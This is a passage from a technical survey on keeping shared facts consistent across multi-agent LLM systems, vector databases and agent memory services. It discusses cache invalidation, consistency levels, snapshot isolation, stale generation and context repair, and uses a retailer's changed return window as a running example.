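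With change notification, the source sends the new content to every copy as soon as it changes. With invalidation, it sends only a notice that the old version is no longer valid, and each copy fetches the new version when someone next asks about it. Both usually take seconds. Invalidation saves traffic when a record changes several times between questions. But if the message to the mobile assistant never arrives, its copy may keep the old 30-day figure until the policy changes again, which could take years.

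Anti-entropy, the periodic comparison of copies, repairs such losses. Demers and colleagues at Xerox PARC described it in 1987 for databases with copies at many sites. Each site regularly picks another at random, and the two compare their contents and resolve any differences. A later version of their paper, *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), treats this as a simple epidemic in which every site is either "susceptible" or "infective". If each site asks one random partner per round, a site without the update stays without it only when its partner lacks it too, so the share of such sites falls from *p* to about *p*². If 10% of the sites still lack the 14-day rule, about 1% lack it after one more round and 0.01% after two.

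Comparing whole databases takes substantial resources, so Demers and colleagues suggested spreading updates by faster methods and using anti-entropy as a backup. They also found that choosing partners uniformly creates a lot of network traffic. In simulations on Xerox's network, favouring nearby sites reduced the traffic and spread updates nearly as fast. MELD, a system for merging claims, also uses anti-entropy.

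Weaviate's *Async Replication* describes a current form of the method in another vector database. Each machine summarises its data in a hash tree, in which every node is a hash of the nodes below it. If two machines have the same hash at the top, their data match. If not, they follow only the branches that differ, so they can find a changed chunk without comparing all their data. By default the machines compare trees every 30 seconds. Lowering the interval to 10 seconds repairs differences sooner but creates more background work. A repair may still take several minutes, because the default settings allow up to five minutes for writes in progress to finish.

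| Method | Delay | Traffic | After a lost message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | Half the interval plus processing time on average; a full interval plus processing time at worst | The whole store, or all changed documents, at every run | The next successful run repairs the copy |
| Expiry time | Half the lifetime on average for a record in constant use; the full lifetime at worst | One fetch per lifetime, even without changes | The assistant repeats its own request |
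| Change notification | Usually seconds | The new content to every copy at each change | The copy stays stale until the next change |
| Invalidation | Usually seconds | A short notice at each change; the content only on request | The copy stays stale until the next change |
| Anti-entropy | Depends on the interval and the number of rounds | A comparison every round, plus the differences | A later comparison repairs the copy |

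For the return window, the retailer could combine invalidation with an hourly comparison of each index against the shared store. Comparing an index's replicas only with one another would miss an old chunk that the pipeline never deleted, because every replica would contain it.

### What vector databases promise after a write

The main vector databases offer several of the guarantees from database research, but by default most of them favour speed over freshness.

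Zilliz's *Consistency Level* describes four consistency levels in the company's managed version of the Milvus database. A search can carry a timestamp, and the machine running it waits until it has received all writes up to that time. The timestamp is the latest time at the Strong level and the time of the client's own latest write at the Session level. At the Eventually level, it is so early that the search never waits. The default level is bounded staleness, and Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel* reference page gives the bound as five seconds.

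According to Weaviate's *Consistency*, users choose whether one replica, a majority or all of them must confirm a write, and make the same choice for responses to a read. The default is a majority for both, which satisfies the *R* + *W* > *N* rule. But the read setting applies only when the database fetches objects that a search has already found. To find them, Weaviate searches the coordinating machine's local index and any other parts of the collection it needs. If that machine missed the update, even a read from all replicas could omit the new chunk.

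How much this matters depends on how the pipeline assigns chunk identifiers. If the 14-day text replaced the 30-day text under the same identifier, the outdated index would probably still return that identifier, and a majority read would fetch the new text. If the new chunk has a new identifier, the outdated index cannot return it. Weaviate calls such cases rare because each write normally goes to every replica.

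Qdrant's defaults are weaker. According to Qdrant's *Consistency Guarantees*, a write succeeds once one replica has confirmed it, and a read uses one replica. Two simultaneous updates to one chunk can leave different values on different replicas. Users can prevent this by sending all writes through one leader, but then writes may fail while the leader is down. If a write reaches too few replicas, Qdrant returns an error but may already have changed some of them, so the pipeline has to resend the write. Users can also direct all of one customer's reads to the same replica, so that a new chunk doesn't appear, vanish and reappear between reads.

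Pinecone's *Check data freshness* describes its indexes as eventually consistent, but explains how to check whether a search reflects a particular write. Every write to a serverless index gets a log sequence number, and every search response includes the highest number it reflects. If the 14-day rule was write 4 and the response has the number 5, the search took the rule into account, although write 5 may have changed it again. A pipeline can use this number to wait until searches reflect a change before reporting it as live. A reply on Pinecone's forum, *There can be a slight delay before new or changed records*, puts the usual delay at seconds. The delay can be longer. Pingoru's *Increase in freshness lag for some namespaces* (2026), a third-party copy of a status notice, lists an 11-hour incident in one region on 5 February, but gives no figure for how far behind the data fell.

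Each of these settings applies only within one database. Pinecone even numbers writes separately for each namespace, a partition of an index. Suppose the retailer's website uses Milvus at the Strong level and its mobile app uses Weaviate with reads from all replicas. If the pipeline updates Milvus and crashes before updating Weaviate, both databases meet their consistency guarantees, but customers still get different answers on the website and the app. According to CocoIndex, its changes to different databases likewise do not form one transaction.

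The promises also apply only once a chunk enters the database, so a strongly consistent search at 09:05 can still return 30 days if the pipeline has not yet processed the edit. To cover every step from the edit to the search result, the retailer would have to attach the policy's own version number to every chunk. After each change, a program could then search every data store for the return window and report which version comes back.

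### Token Coherence

Processor cores face a similar problem. Each core keeps copies of memory in its own cache, and a write by one core makes the copies in other caches outdated. The MESI protocol, which dates from 1984, tracks every copy in one of four states. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, applies the same states to agents' copies of shared documents:

- **Modified:** the agent has changed its copy but not yet saved it centrally, and all other copies are invalid.
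- **Exclusive:** only this agent has a valid copy, which matches the central one, so it may write without notifying anyone.
- **Shared:** several agents may have valid copies.
- **Invalid:** the copy is outdated, and the agent must fetch a new one before using it.

Suppose the website assistant, the mobile assistant and the policy team's agent all hold version 7 of the returns policy, which gives customers 30 days, and each copy is in the Shared state. To edit the policy, the policy agent asks a central authority for ownership. The authority marks the other two copies Invalid, notifies their assistants and makes the policy agent's copy Exclusive. When the policy agent changes the limit to 14 days, its copy becomes Modified. It then commits the change, the authority stores version 8, and the copy goes back to Shared. When a customer next asks the mobile assistant about returns, the assistant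 fetches version 8 because its copy is Invalid.

This sequence is eager invalidation. For most uses, Parakhin recommends a lazy variant, which sends the notices only at the commit. Until then, the other assistants keep using version 7, which is reasonable because it is still the official policy.

The aim is to save tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Parakhin compares the protocol with broadcasting, in which every agent receives the full text of every shared document at every step. For *n* agents, *S* steps and a document of *d* tokens, broadcasting uses *nSd* tokens. With invalidation, each agent fetches the document at most once at the start and once after each of *W* writes, so the total is at most *n*(1 + *W*)*d*. Parakhin uses the looser limit *n*(*n* + *W*)*d*, so invalidation saves at least 1 − (*n* + *W*)/*S* of the tokens that broadcasting uses. With four agents,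 40 steps and two writes, the saving is at least 85%.

In simulations of that case, with three documents of 4,096 tokens each, the average saving was 95.0%. It fell to 84.2% when half of the agents' actions were writes. The simulated agents picked documents uniformly at random, and Parakhin doubts that real workloads look like this. Broadcasting is also an easy baseline to beat, since simply letting copies expire after ten steps saved 70.2% in a scenario where lazy invalidation saved 92.3%.

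Lazy invalidation performs less well with agents that keep only a reference to a document and fetch the text on demand, as many retrieval-based assistants do. In this setting it used 341,036 tokens, while the eager variant, which refilled the agents' caches at every write, used 16,798.

For the return window, how long an agent can keep using an outdated copy matters more than the number of tokens. Parakhin reports that a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a specification, confirmed a limit of three steps in a system of three agents. But the published specification doesn't limit the number of reads between fetches, and its rule subtracts a version number from a count of reads. Five consecutive reads of version 1 would break the rule, since 5 − 1 is more than 3, so the result can't come from that specification alone. The model checking did show that invalidation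 is necessary, because without it two agents could soon hold conflicting modified copies.

The protocol assumes that every notice eventually arrives and that the central authority never fails, so a real system would need expiry times or anti-entropy as a backup. The authority also takes ownership back from an agent that has not committed within a time limit, which is 30 seconds by default. On slow machines, Parakhin saw it revert valid writes because the model had not finished generating in time. A slow policy agent could lose the 14-day rule this way.

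### MemClaw, a shared memory under test

Measurements from a working product are rare. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. Three of the five authors work at Caura.ai, and the group built both MemClaw and the test program, ArgusFleet. They ran the tests on the live service in May 2026, using one customer account, and did not compare MemClaw with any rival product.

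In the first test, an agent wrote 40 facts for its own group. Three other agents in the group and two unauthorised agents outside it then searched for each fact. The agents in the group found the fact within 30 seconds in 117 of 120 searches, and the outside agents did so in none of their 80. Margalit and colleagues attributed the three misses to ranking, because similar facts could push the right one out of the results.

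To measure the delay, ArgusFleet wrote eight more facts and searched for each one every 250 milliseconds, starting when the write finished. The median time until a fact became visible was 0.83 seconds, and the longest was 1.97 seconds. Every fact turned up in the first search, so the delay is essentially the duration of a search. An earlier version of the study reported tens of seconds because a fault in the test program made searches queue.

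Most of the waiting happens during the write because, in the mode tested, MemClaw finishes processing a fact before it confirms the write. This took 1.84 seconds at the median in the contradiction test, but more than 19 seconds for the slowest 1% of successful writes. A program that times out after ten seconds might report a failure when the write is about to succeed.

The contradiction test showed that MemClaw runs its checks in the wrong order. ArgusFleet sent 200 pairs of conflicting values for the same subject and attribute, such as two regions for one server, and MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates. Its duplicate filter compares embeddings before the service stores a write, but its contradiction detector works on stored records. "Returns: 14 days" and "returns: 30 days" are nearly the same text, so the filter tends to block the writes that the detector is meant to catch.

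Supersession worked in all 90 pairs where the service accepted both writes. The service marked the older record as outdated and linked the newer one to it within about six seconds. Many of the 206 rejections involved identical texts, partly because the test program did not vary its wording enough, and the study does not separate this effect from the real fault. The detector also covers only attributes that the service treats as having a single value. It never ran in an earlier attempt because the testers had chosen an attribute that the service did not treat this way.

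If the filter rejected the retailer's 14-day rule, the store would keep 30 days as its only active record, and a later check would find no contradiction. The study's test for stale reads would miss this error too. It found no case among 200 in which a search returned two active values, but it did not count cases in which only the old value remained. Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction detector first, or loosening the filter, for writes that name their subject, attribute and value. A pipeline can also guard against this error by reading the record back after a duplicate error instead of assuming that the new rule is already there.

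Access rules need to cover every way an agent can read a change. MemClaw filtered searches by group, but when an agent requested a record by its identifier, it checked only whether the agent belonged to the same customer account. An agent could therefore read another group's record without the required trust level. The operators fixed this the next day. In a retest of direct requests, all 36 unauthorised requests failed and all 36 authorised requests across groups succeeded.

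In a test with a key valid for the whole account, the search filter also let 72 of 164 searches return records outside the searching agent's scope. The retest did not include these searches.

MemClaw did best on provenance. ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its start with the right author at each step. In earlier runs, some chains broke because the test program exceeded the limit of ten writes per second and the service rejected the excess writes. A pipeline that updates thousands of chunks at once could lose changes in the same way unless it slows down or retries rejected writes.

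### Deletions

When one replica has a chunk and another doesn't, either a new chunk has not reached the second replica or a deletion has not reached the first. Copying every missing chunk would therefore bring back deleted ones. Weaviate's documentation describes three policies. One gives deletions no special treatment and may restore the chunk. Another always deletes it. The default since version 1.36 follows whichever operation has the later timestamp, so it depends on accurate clocks. In one of Weaviate's examples, an object deleted at timestamp 100 and then recreated at timestamp 90 stays deleted.

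To compare times, a database has to keep a record of the deletion, often called a tombstone. Vespa, a search engine that also handles embeddings, copies tombstones between replicas as it does documents and keeps the newest version. Demers and colleagues called these records death certificates and noted that keeping them longer takes more space but makes old data less likely to return. If a database discards tombstones after 30 days, a branch server that has been offline for 40 days can bring back a deleted chunk and spread it as if it were new. Rebuilding that server's copy from the source is safer than merging it.

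European Union law requires organisations to pass on deletions of personal data. In certain cases, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their data, including data in its own indexes and local copies. Under Article 19, the organisation must also tell each recipient it has disclosed the data to about any correction, erasure or restriction of processing, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must tell them who the recipients are.

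Suppose a retailer has shared a customer's complaint about a pair of shoes, including her name and address, with a delivery company that has its own assistant. If she has the right to have the complaint erased and exercises it, the retailer must delete the complaint and all the chunks made from it, and notify the delivery company. To do this reliably, it needs a log of every partner that received the complaint, whether through a nightly export or a live query. The tombstone should contain only an identifier, because one with her name in it would be another copy of her data. The delivery company's index may still contain the complaint after the company confirms that it received the notice, so the retailer should also ask it to search for the complaint.

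## When facts change while an answer is being produced

An assistant often reads several records for one answer, and a record can change between reads. Suppose the shared store holds a one-line summary of each policy as well as the full text. Just before 09:00, the website assistant fetches the summary of the returns policy, which gives 30 days. The policy team then changes both records to 14 days. The assistant next fetches the full text to cite as its source, so the customer reads "30 days" above a link to a passage that gives 14. Each read returned the current value, so linearizability would not have prevented this mismatch.

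*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) named this error read skew. The paper describes it using transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Transaction A reads record *x*, transaction B changes *x* and *y* and commits (makes its changes permanent), and A then reads *y*. A now has values of *x* and *y* that the database never contained at the same time.

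The same paper defined snapshot isolation, which prevents read skew. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, plus its own changes. Its reads never wait for a writer, provided the database keeps old versions long enough. The website assistant would get 30 days from both records, so its answer would be a moment out of date but match its source.

For writes, snapshot isolation adds a rule called first-committer-wins. When a transaction tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction has changed any of the same records since the first one began. If two clerks both read a stock of ten pairs of shoes and each sells one, both will try to write nine. The database accepts one write and makes the other clerk start again, which prevents a lost update.

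The check ignores records that a transaction has only read. Suppose two bank accounts hold €50 each, and the bank lets either go negative as long as their total doesn't. Two simultaneous withdrawals of €90, one from each account, both read a total of €100 and both commit, leaving a total of −€80. Berenson and colleagues called this write skew. Many organisations accept the risk. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes Amazon's distributed SQL database, which offers only snapshot isolation, partly because transactions abort far less often when only competing writes count as conflicts.

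### Cognee and Hindsight

A database snapshot normally covers only the reads inside one transaction, but memory services for agents often spread a single lookup over several connections or databases. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (Qiu and Chen, 2026) measured the consequences in two such services, Cognee and Hindsight.

In the configuration tested, Cognee stores its knowledge in a relational database, a vector database and a graph database. By default, an update stages the new source text, writes the new graph and vector entries, withdraws the old chunks and then publishes the official record. A recall (one complete lookup) during an update can find both old and new content. One recall returned two passages for the same document. In one passage, Alice lived in Seattle and worked at Company X, and in the other she lived in San Francisco and worked at Company Y.

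To measure how often this happens under load, Qiu and Chen sent Cognee about 20 recalls a second for a minute while they updated its one changing document. They made either three updates about 21 seconds apart or four within 0.3 seconds. Ten repetitions gave 12,010 recalls for each combination of update pattern and read method.

| Read method | Conflicting recalls, spaced updates | Conflicting recalls, bursts | Rejected recalls, both patterns |
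|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 199 | 284 | 52 |
| Reading twice | 126 | 166 | 6,055 |
| Read/write lock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch validation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without protection, 1.7% of recalls returned conflicting evidence when updates were spaced out and 2.4% when they came in bursts. These rates depend heavily on how often the document changes. Each update caused about seven conflicting recalls, which is about a third of a second of traffic. At the same traffic, a policy that changed once a day would cause about seven conflicts in 1.7 million recalls. An agent's memory that changes with every conversation would cause many more.

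Cognee can also rebuild a document's entries from scratch, removing the old ones before adding the new ones. In the same load tests, rebuilds caused no conflicts, but 2.7% to 3.9% of unprotected recalls failed or came back incomplete.

Reading twice means running the whole recall again and delivering the second result. This doesn't help if the second recall also falls within the update. In 20 tests that paused a recall at a critical moment, both results conflicted every time. Under load, the extra work also overwhelmed the service, which rejected about a quarter of all requests. Of the recalls it delivered, 1.4% to 1.8% still conflicted.

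The read/write lock prevents recalls and updates from running at the same time. A recall takes shared permission to read and keeps it until it has loaded every result into the response. Any number of recalls can hold this permission at once. An update needs exclusive permission, so it waits for current recalls to finish. New recalls must wait from the time the update joins the queue until it has completed and passed its checks, because otherwise a steady stream of recalls could delay it forever.

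Epoch validation lets an update start while recalls are still running, and uses a counter to detect any overlap:

1. The store has a generation number, say 6. An even number means that the data are ready to read.
2. Before an update changes anything, it raises the number to 7. An odd number means that an update is in progress.
3. If the update succeeds, it raises the number to 8.
4. A recall waits for an even number, notes it, collects its results and then checks the number again. If the number is the same, the service delivers the results. Otherwise it discards them and tries again, up to eight times within the request's original deadline.

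Both methods delivered complete, matching evidence for all 24,020 recalls. The lock makes an update wait for running recalls, whereas epoch validation lets it start at once but makes some recalls repeat their work. During bursts, the 95th percentile of recall time (the time within which 95% of recalls finish) averaged 1,475 milliseconds with epoch validation and 1,185 with the lock. The 95th percentile of update time was 109 milliseconds shorter with epoch validation. With spaced updates, the difference in recall time could have been due to chance.

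Epoch validation discarded 192 results during these runs, and Qiu and Chen later found no conflict in any of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from making recalls wait for updates to finish, rather than from the final check. In the tests that paused a recall on purpose, the check discarded all 40 conflicting results.

With either method, new recalls have to wait until an update finishes. A store with slow updates could instead build the new version alongside the old one and switch when it is ready. Qiu and Chen discuss this design but do not test it. It needs more storage, and each recall would have to read the same version from all three databases.

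An update can also fail halfway. When Qiu and Chen interrupted default updates before Cognee had withdrawn the old chunks, all 50 unprotected test recalls returned conflicting evidence. When they interrupted updates after the withdrawal but before Cognee had published the official record, all 50 recalls returned complete new content, even though the official record was still the old one.

Both the lock and epoch validation mark the store as dirty after a failure and refuse every recall until a later update succeeds. This prevented the 50 conflicting results but also withheld the 50 coherent ones. Repeating the update made Cognee rebuild the entries, which restored service in every run. If nobody repeats the update, the refusals can continue indefinitely, so a retailer would need an automatic retry or at least an alarm.

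Hindsight's problem was easier to fix because all the reads go to one PostgreSQL database. The service finds observations, which are statements derived from source texts, and fetches the sources in a later query. These queries can use different connections, and a transaction on one connection doesn't cover another. PostgreSQL lets a transaction export its snapshot for others to import, so Qiu and Chen made all the connections in a recall share one snapshot. In ten pairs of deliberately timed tests, every unprotected recall conflicted and none of those with a shared snapshot did.

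At the 95th percentile, the time spent on reads rose from 19 to 29 milliseconds, and the time for the whole request rose from 79 to 94. A single client completed 21% fewer recalls in the same time, just over the 20% limit that Qiu and Chen had set in advance. In ordinary traffic, only one of 2,551 unprotected recalls conflicted, too few for a useful comparison.

These experiments show that both services can return mismatched evidence, but the measured rates would not carry over to a company's system. The test stores were small, with one changing source and embeddings of only eight numbers. In Cognee, a single process controlled all reads and writes, whereas a system with several servers would need them all to use the same lock or counter. Qiu and Chen examined only the evidence the services returned, so they did not measure how often a model would have passed a conflict on to a user.

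### Reading, generating and writing

A model may take seconds or minutes to produce its output after the last read, and facts can change during that time too. Khan divides an agent's operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies the values of some shared records and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, the agent saves its results to shared memory in a single step.

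Stale generation occurs when another agent changes a record after an agent reads it but before that agent commits its results. Suppose an agent reads record *c* at time *r* and commits its results at time *w*, and another agent writes *c* at time *u*. The anomaly requires *r* < *u* < *w* and a new value that differs from the one the first agent read.

In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads the trip date, 14 June, at time 0 and starts drafting a reservation. At time 1, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. At time 2, the flight agent commits a booking for 14 June. This meets the definition because the change came between the read and the commit, and the two dates differ. No component has failed, so there is no error message. If the user had saved 14 June again at time 1, the order of events would be the same but there would be no anomaly.

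Khan formalises three other anomalies:

- **Causal cascade:** an operation stays in force after the system has undone another operation that it relied on. For example, a hotel reservation may survive the cancellation of the flight booking that determined its dates.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent issues several actions in one order, but they take effect in another.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes it before the call.

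Each of Khan's levels rules out one more anomaly than the level below.

| Level | Anomalies it rules out |
|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | Stale generation |
| L2 | Stale generation and causal cascade |
| L3 | The same two and tool-effect reordering |
| L4 | All four |

The order of the levels is partly a choice. Four anomalies allow 16 combinations of guarantees, and there are 24 ways to add the guarantees one at a time. A system can therefore prevent causal cascades without reaching L1. Khan treats disagreement between replicas separately, because the three-phase model has only one store.

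Tool-effect reordering can be hard to notice afterwards. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, runs the tool calls from one model response concurrently. Khan gave gpt-4o-mini five tools to create a database, prepare it in three steps and then open it to live traffic. The model issued several calls at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order. With the simulated delays Khan used, the system could open a database to traffic before creating it. LangGraph still listed the results in the original order, so the transcript looked correct. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem.

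### Why a snapshot does not prevent stale generation

The flight agent's snapshot was correct, because 14 June was the latest date at time 0. A snapshot makes an agent's reads consistent with one another, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing the data while the model generates. Khan confirmed this by using a model checker to find a five-state history that satisfies the snapshot condition and still contains stale generation.

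First-committer-wins doesn't help either. The flight agent writes a booking, while the user's agent writes the trip date. Because these are different records, a database that checks only for competing writes to the same record lets both commit.

To prevent the wrong booking, the system has to protect what the agent read as well as what it writes. With locking, the flight agent locks the trip date before reading it, and nobody can change the date until the agent commits. Until then, the user's change either waits or fails. In Khan's scripted tests, the locking system dropped conflicting operations, about 41% of the total, so a careless implementation could lose the user's new date.

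With validation, the user can change the date at any time. When the flight agent tries to commit, the system compares the versions of the records the agent read with the current versions. The trip date has changed, so the system aborts the operation, and the agent starts again with 21 June. This check has to happen before the agent contacts the airline, because aborting a database write doesn't cancel a ticket. A change could still arrive in the short time between the check and the booking.

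Khan's snapshot-isolation system includes this validation, which makes it stricter than the original definition, but by default it skips operations that write nothing, such as an ordinary RAG answer. If the model spends ten seconds on an answer about returns and the policy changes after five, the assistant still tells the customer the old figure of 30 days. A stricter setting validates these operations too. An assistant could do much the same by checking the policy's version number again before sending the answer.

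### How often it happens and what prevention costs

Khan measured stale generation in three workloads, running 100 sessions of each with agents based on gpt-4o. The rates depended largely on how Khan designed the workloads. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions when a planner finished its work before an executor read it, in 35% when the reads and writes of a three-agent support team sometimes overlapped, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both had to read the same document before either could write. These results show that the detector can distinguish these situations, but they don't show how common stale generation is in practice.

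Evidence from other systems suggests that how often facts change while an answer is being produced depends on whether agents share records they can overwrite. Khan found no cases in 600 recorded runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures, but most of those runs had no such records. In a workload modelled on a public template with a shared workspace, it happened in 90 of 100 sessions.

A stale read doesn't always affect the result. Khan gave agents the newer value and checked whether they would have decided differently. A reviewer agent assessing a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, and an engineer agent did so in 18 of 33. An editor agent that wrote a definition without relying on the earlier text changed its decision in none of 100 cases.

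When the three workloads were run again, locking prevented every case of stale generation. Snapshot isolation with validation prevented all but 3% of cases in the support workload, and those came from an agent that read without writing.

Validation added about 8% more tokens in the planner workload, the only one where Khan could distinguish the increase from random variation. Locking added little cost in two of the workloads but much more in the support workload, where it raised the price of a thousand sessions from $3.23 to $5.21 (1.6 times) with gpt-4o and from $12.36 to $27.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan puts the increase with Claude at no more than 2.3 times.

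Validation uses more tokens as conflicts increase, because each abort means generating the output again. In a separate test with up to 16 agents competing for the same records, the extra token use was roughly 1.08 times the share of operations that aborted, so if one operation in ten aborts, the system uses about 11% more tokens. The overhead would be acceptable for a return window that changes once a year, but high for a document that many agents edit constantly.

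The clearest case from real software, which is simpler than stale generation, comes from deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance. Users saw a to-do list while the agent was working, but it disappeared when the run ended. A later step had sent an empty value for the list, and LangGraph's default rule let the latest write replace everything before it. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Adding deer-flow's own merge rule preserved both, but that rule clashed with another component that defined the same list differently.

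Khan found similar losses in Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory. When four agents added their next steps to a shared plan at the same time, 18 of 24 additions disappeared. Letta gives each agent the current block at every generation step, so Khan classifies these losses as lost updates rather than stale generation. In both products, a merge rule or a separate section for each agent would prevent these losses without making agents wait.

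### MemTxn and SemIso

Two designs from the summer of 2026 apply transactions to agents. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) controls what an agent may write to its long-term memory. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) controls which versions of prompts, policies, models, search indexes and tools a long-running agent may combine.

MemTxn accepts a proposed fact only if it cites a passage that occurs in the source and contains all the words of the new value in the same order. In one example, a returns policy changes from 14 days to 30. The source supports "30-day", so MemTxn stores this as a new version, links it to the old one and makes it active. It rejects a version with an added "not", whose words all occur in the cited passage but in a different order.

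In tests, this rule accepted all 60 correct facts and rejected all 179 altered ones, while the best alternative wrongly accepted 49. But the alterations were added negations, reordered words and substitutions from outside the source, which the rule is designed to catch. It would miss an omission. If the source reads "we do not accept returns after 30 days", the value "accept returns after 30 days" would pass because its words all appear in the source in the same order. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't establish whether a fact is true or who did what to whom.

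When stored facts conflict, MemTxn shows the model only the newest one. In five model settings, this raised scores by 17 to 24 points out of 100 over ordinary embedding search. The benchmark counts the latest statement as correct even when it is false, so MemTxn gets full marks for repeating an update that says the French director Cédric Klapisch is a citizen of Malaysia.

MemTxn also saves a list of all active versions before each update. After a fault, it restores the whole list, so it doesn't need to identify which records the failed update touched. This worked in all 272 runs of the hardest tests, which had 64 active records and 16 damaged ones. Restoring only the targeted record failed in all 136 runs with partly completed updates or inconsistent logs. However, Cui and colleagues did not design MemTxn for simultaneous updates. MemTxn would accept the flight agent's booking for 14 June,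 because the user's original message supports that date.

Mozafari discusses agents that pause, for instance to wait for a manager's approval. Suppose a refund agent reads version 7 of the returns policy, with the 30-day window, and then pauses. The policy team publishes version 8 before the manager approves. The agent might then judge one pair of shoes by version 7 and another by version 8.

Mozafari calls this semantic read skew and defines three related errors. In compatibility skew, the agent combines versions that don't work together, such as a new embedding model with an index built for the old one. The search runs without an error but may return the wrong documents. In context escape, a helper agent starts with the latest versions instead of those its parent was using. In merge skew, the system combines the results of two parallel branches that used incompatible versions.

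The proposed solution, SemIso, keeps a list of the resource versions an agent has used and saves it with the agent's progress. At the strictest level, Semantic Snapshot Isolation, the agent keeps using each version it started with, and any new resource must be compatible with those on the list. The agent's helpers and branches inherit the list. Weaker levels drop some of these requirements. A research assistant, for example, could switch to newer versions as long as they remain compatible with one another. Unlike in a database snapshot, the versions don't have to come from the same moment, since an old index can still work with the old model that built it.

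Mozafari reproduced all four errors in LangGraph, and SemIso prevented them. Fixing every version at the start also prevented them, but that method failed when an agent discovered a tool later. SemIso's checks took less than a tenth of a millisecond in at least 95% of cases, excluding the overhead of keeping old versions available. If a provider withdraws an old version, the agent has to stop or continue with a weaker guarantee.

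How often these errors occur in practice is unknown. Among the 100 most popular public LangGraph codebases that Mozafari examined, 54 could save and resume their work, and four of those (7.4%) had no visible protection against changing resources. The audit did not look for actual errors. SemIso's strictest level is sufficient only for agents that read resources without changing them, so it doesn't cover the trip date, which other agents can overwrite.

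When the policy changes mid-answer, SemIso lets the refund agent continue with version 7, while validation makes it start again with version 8. If the customer applied for the refund before 09:00, keeping the old policy may well be fairer. But a flight agent should start again, because a booking for the old date is useless to the traveller.

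## Conclusions, plans and cached answers based on old facts

When the retailer cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a planning agent may already have stored the instruction "refund the shoes" for a pair bought 20 days earlier. The instruction is based on the 30-day rule but doesn't include it. Updating the policy, its copies and its chunks leaves the instruction unchanged, so another agent may still carry it out an hour later.

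The instruction is a derived record, meaning that a model or program produced it from other records. Summaries, cached answers and notes from earlier conversations are derived records too. Stale generation happens within a single operation, but an outdated derived record can mislead agents for months.

Memory services for agents produce many such records because the model writes new memories from both new messages and related older memories. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of long conversations. Deleting an original message leaves the memories made from it in place. According to Ding and colleagues, tools that let users delete a memory likewise leave behind the summaries and embeddings made from it. Fulfilling a customer's erasure request therefore requires deleting the derived records as well.

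*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested how leftover conclusions affect answers, using 462 questions asked after someone had corrected a fact. When a conclusion drawn from the wrong fact stayed in memory, 90.7% of the answers were right. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from what the conclusion said and not from the extra text. Correcting only the source worked less well the longer the error had been there, because more conclusions had been drawn from it.

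Looking for contradictions would miss many of these records. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) points out that a change can make a planned meeting impossible without contradicting the record of the plan. Similarly, one can't tell whether "Refund the shoes" contradicts "returns: 14 days" without knowing when the customer bought them.

### Text already in a conversation

An agent's own conversation also contains old facts. When it reads a file or searches a store, the result stays in its context (the text the model receives at every later step) even after the source changes. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), a coding agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no because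 its context still contains the old number.

Liu and colleagues built Concord to repair the context in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version and the part the agent read. It stores this link in both directions, so that it can also get from a source to every result taken from it.
2. **Invalidation.** When a source changes, Concord marks the affected results as stale. An edit to line 80 doesn't affect an agent that read only lines 1 to 20.
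3. **Reconciliation.** Concord replaces the stale text with the current version, adds a warning, leaves the text out of later prompts, or makes the agent read the source again.

The tested version of Concord replaces the text after a small edit, such as swapping 30 for 14 in a sentence. After a large rewrite, it removes the text and tells the agent to read the file again.

The test had 40 tasks based on HotPotQA questions. Liu and colleagues replaced a supporting fact in a file with a plausible false one, then restored the original as soon as the agent had read the false one. They counted the agent as recovered if its final answer matched the restored file. They compared Concord with three alternatives: no repair, an alert that a file had changed, and a tool the agent had to use before answering, which showed the old and new text.

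| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Old and new text | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

An alert helped mainly when the agent reread a file afterward. In the GLM runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it did so, but in only 6 of the other 22.

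Concord got its perfect score under favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues constructed every change, and all the sources were local files. The prototype also detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made in an ordinary text editor. Concord repairs only tool results, so if the agent has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" into a summary or a plan, Concord leaves that sentence unchanged.

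### A current copy and an outdated plan

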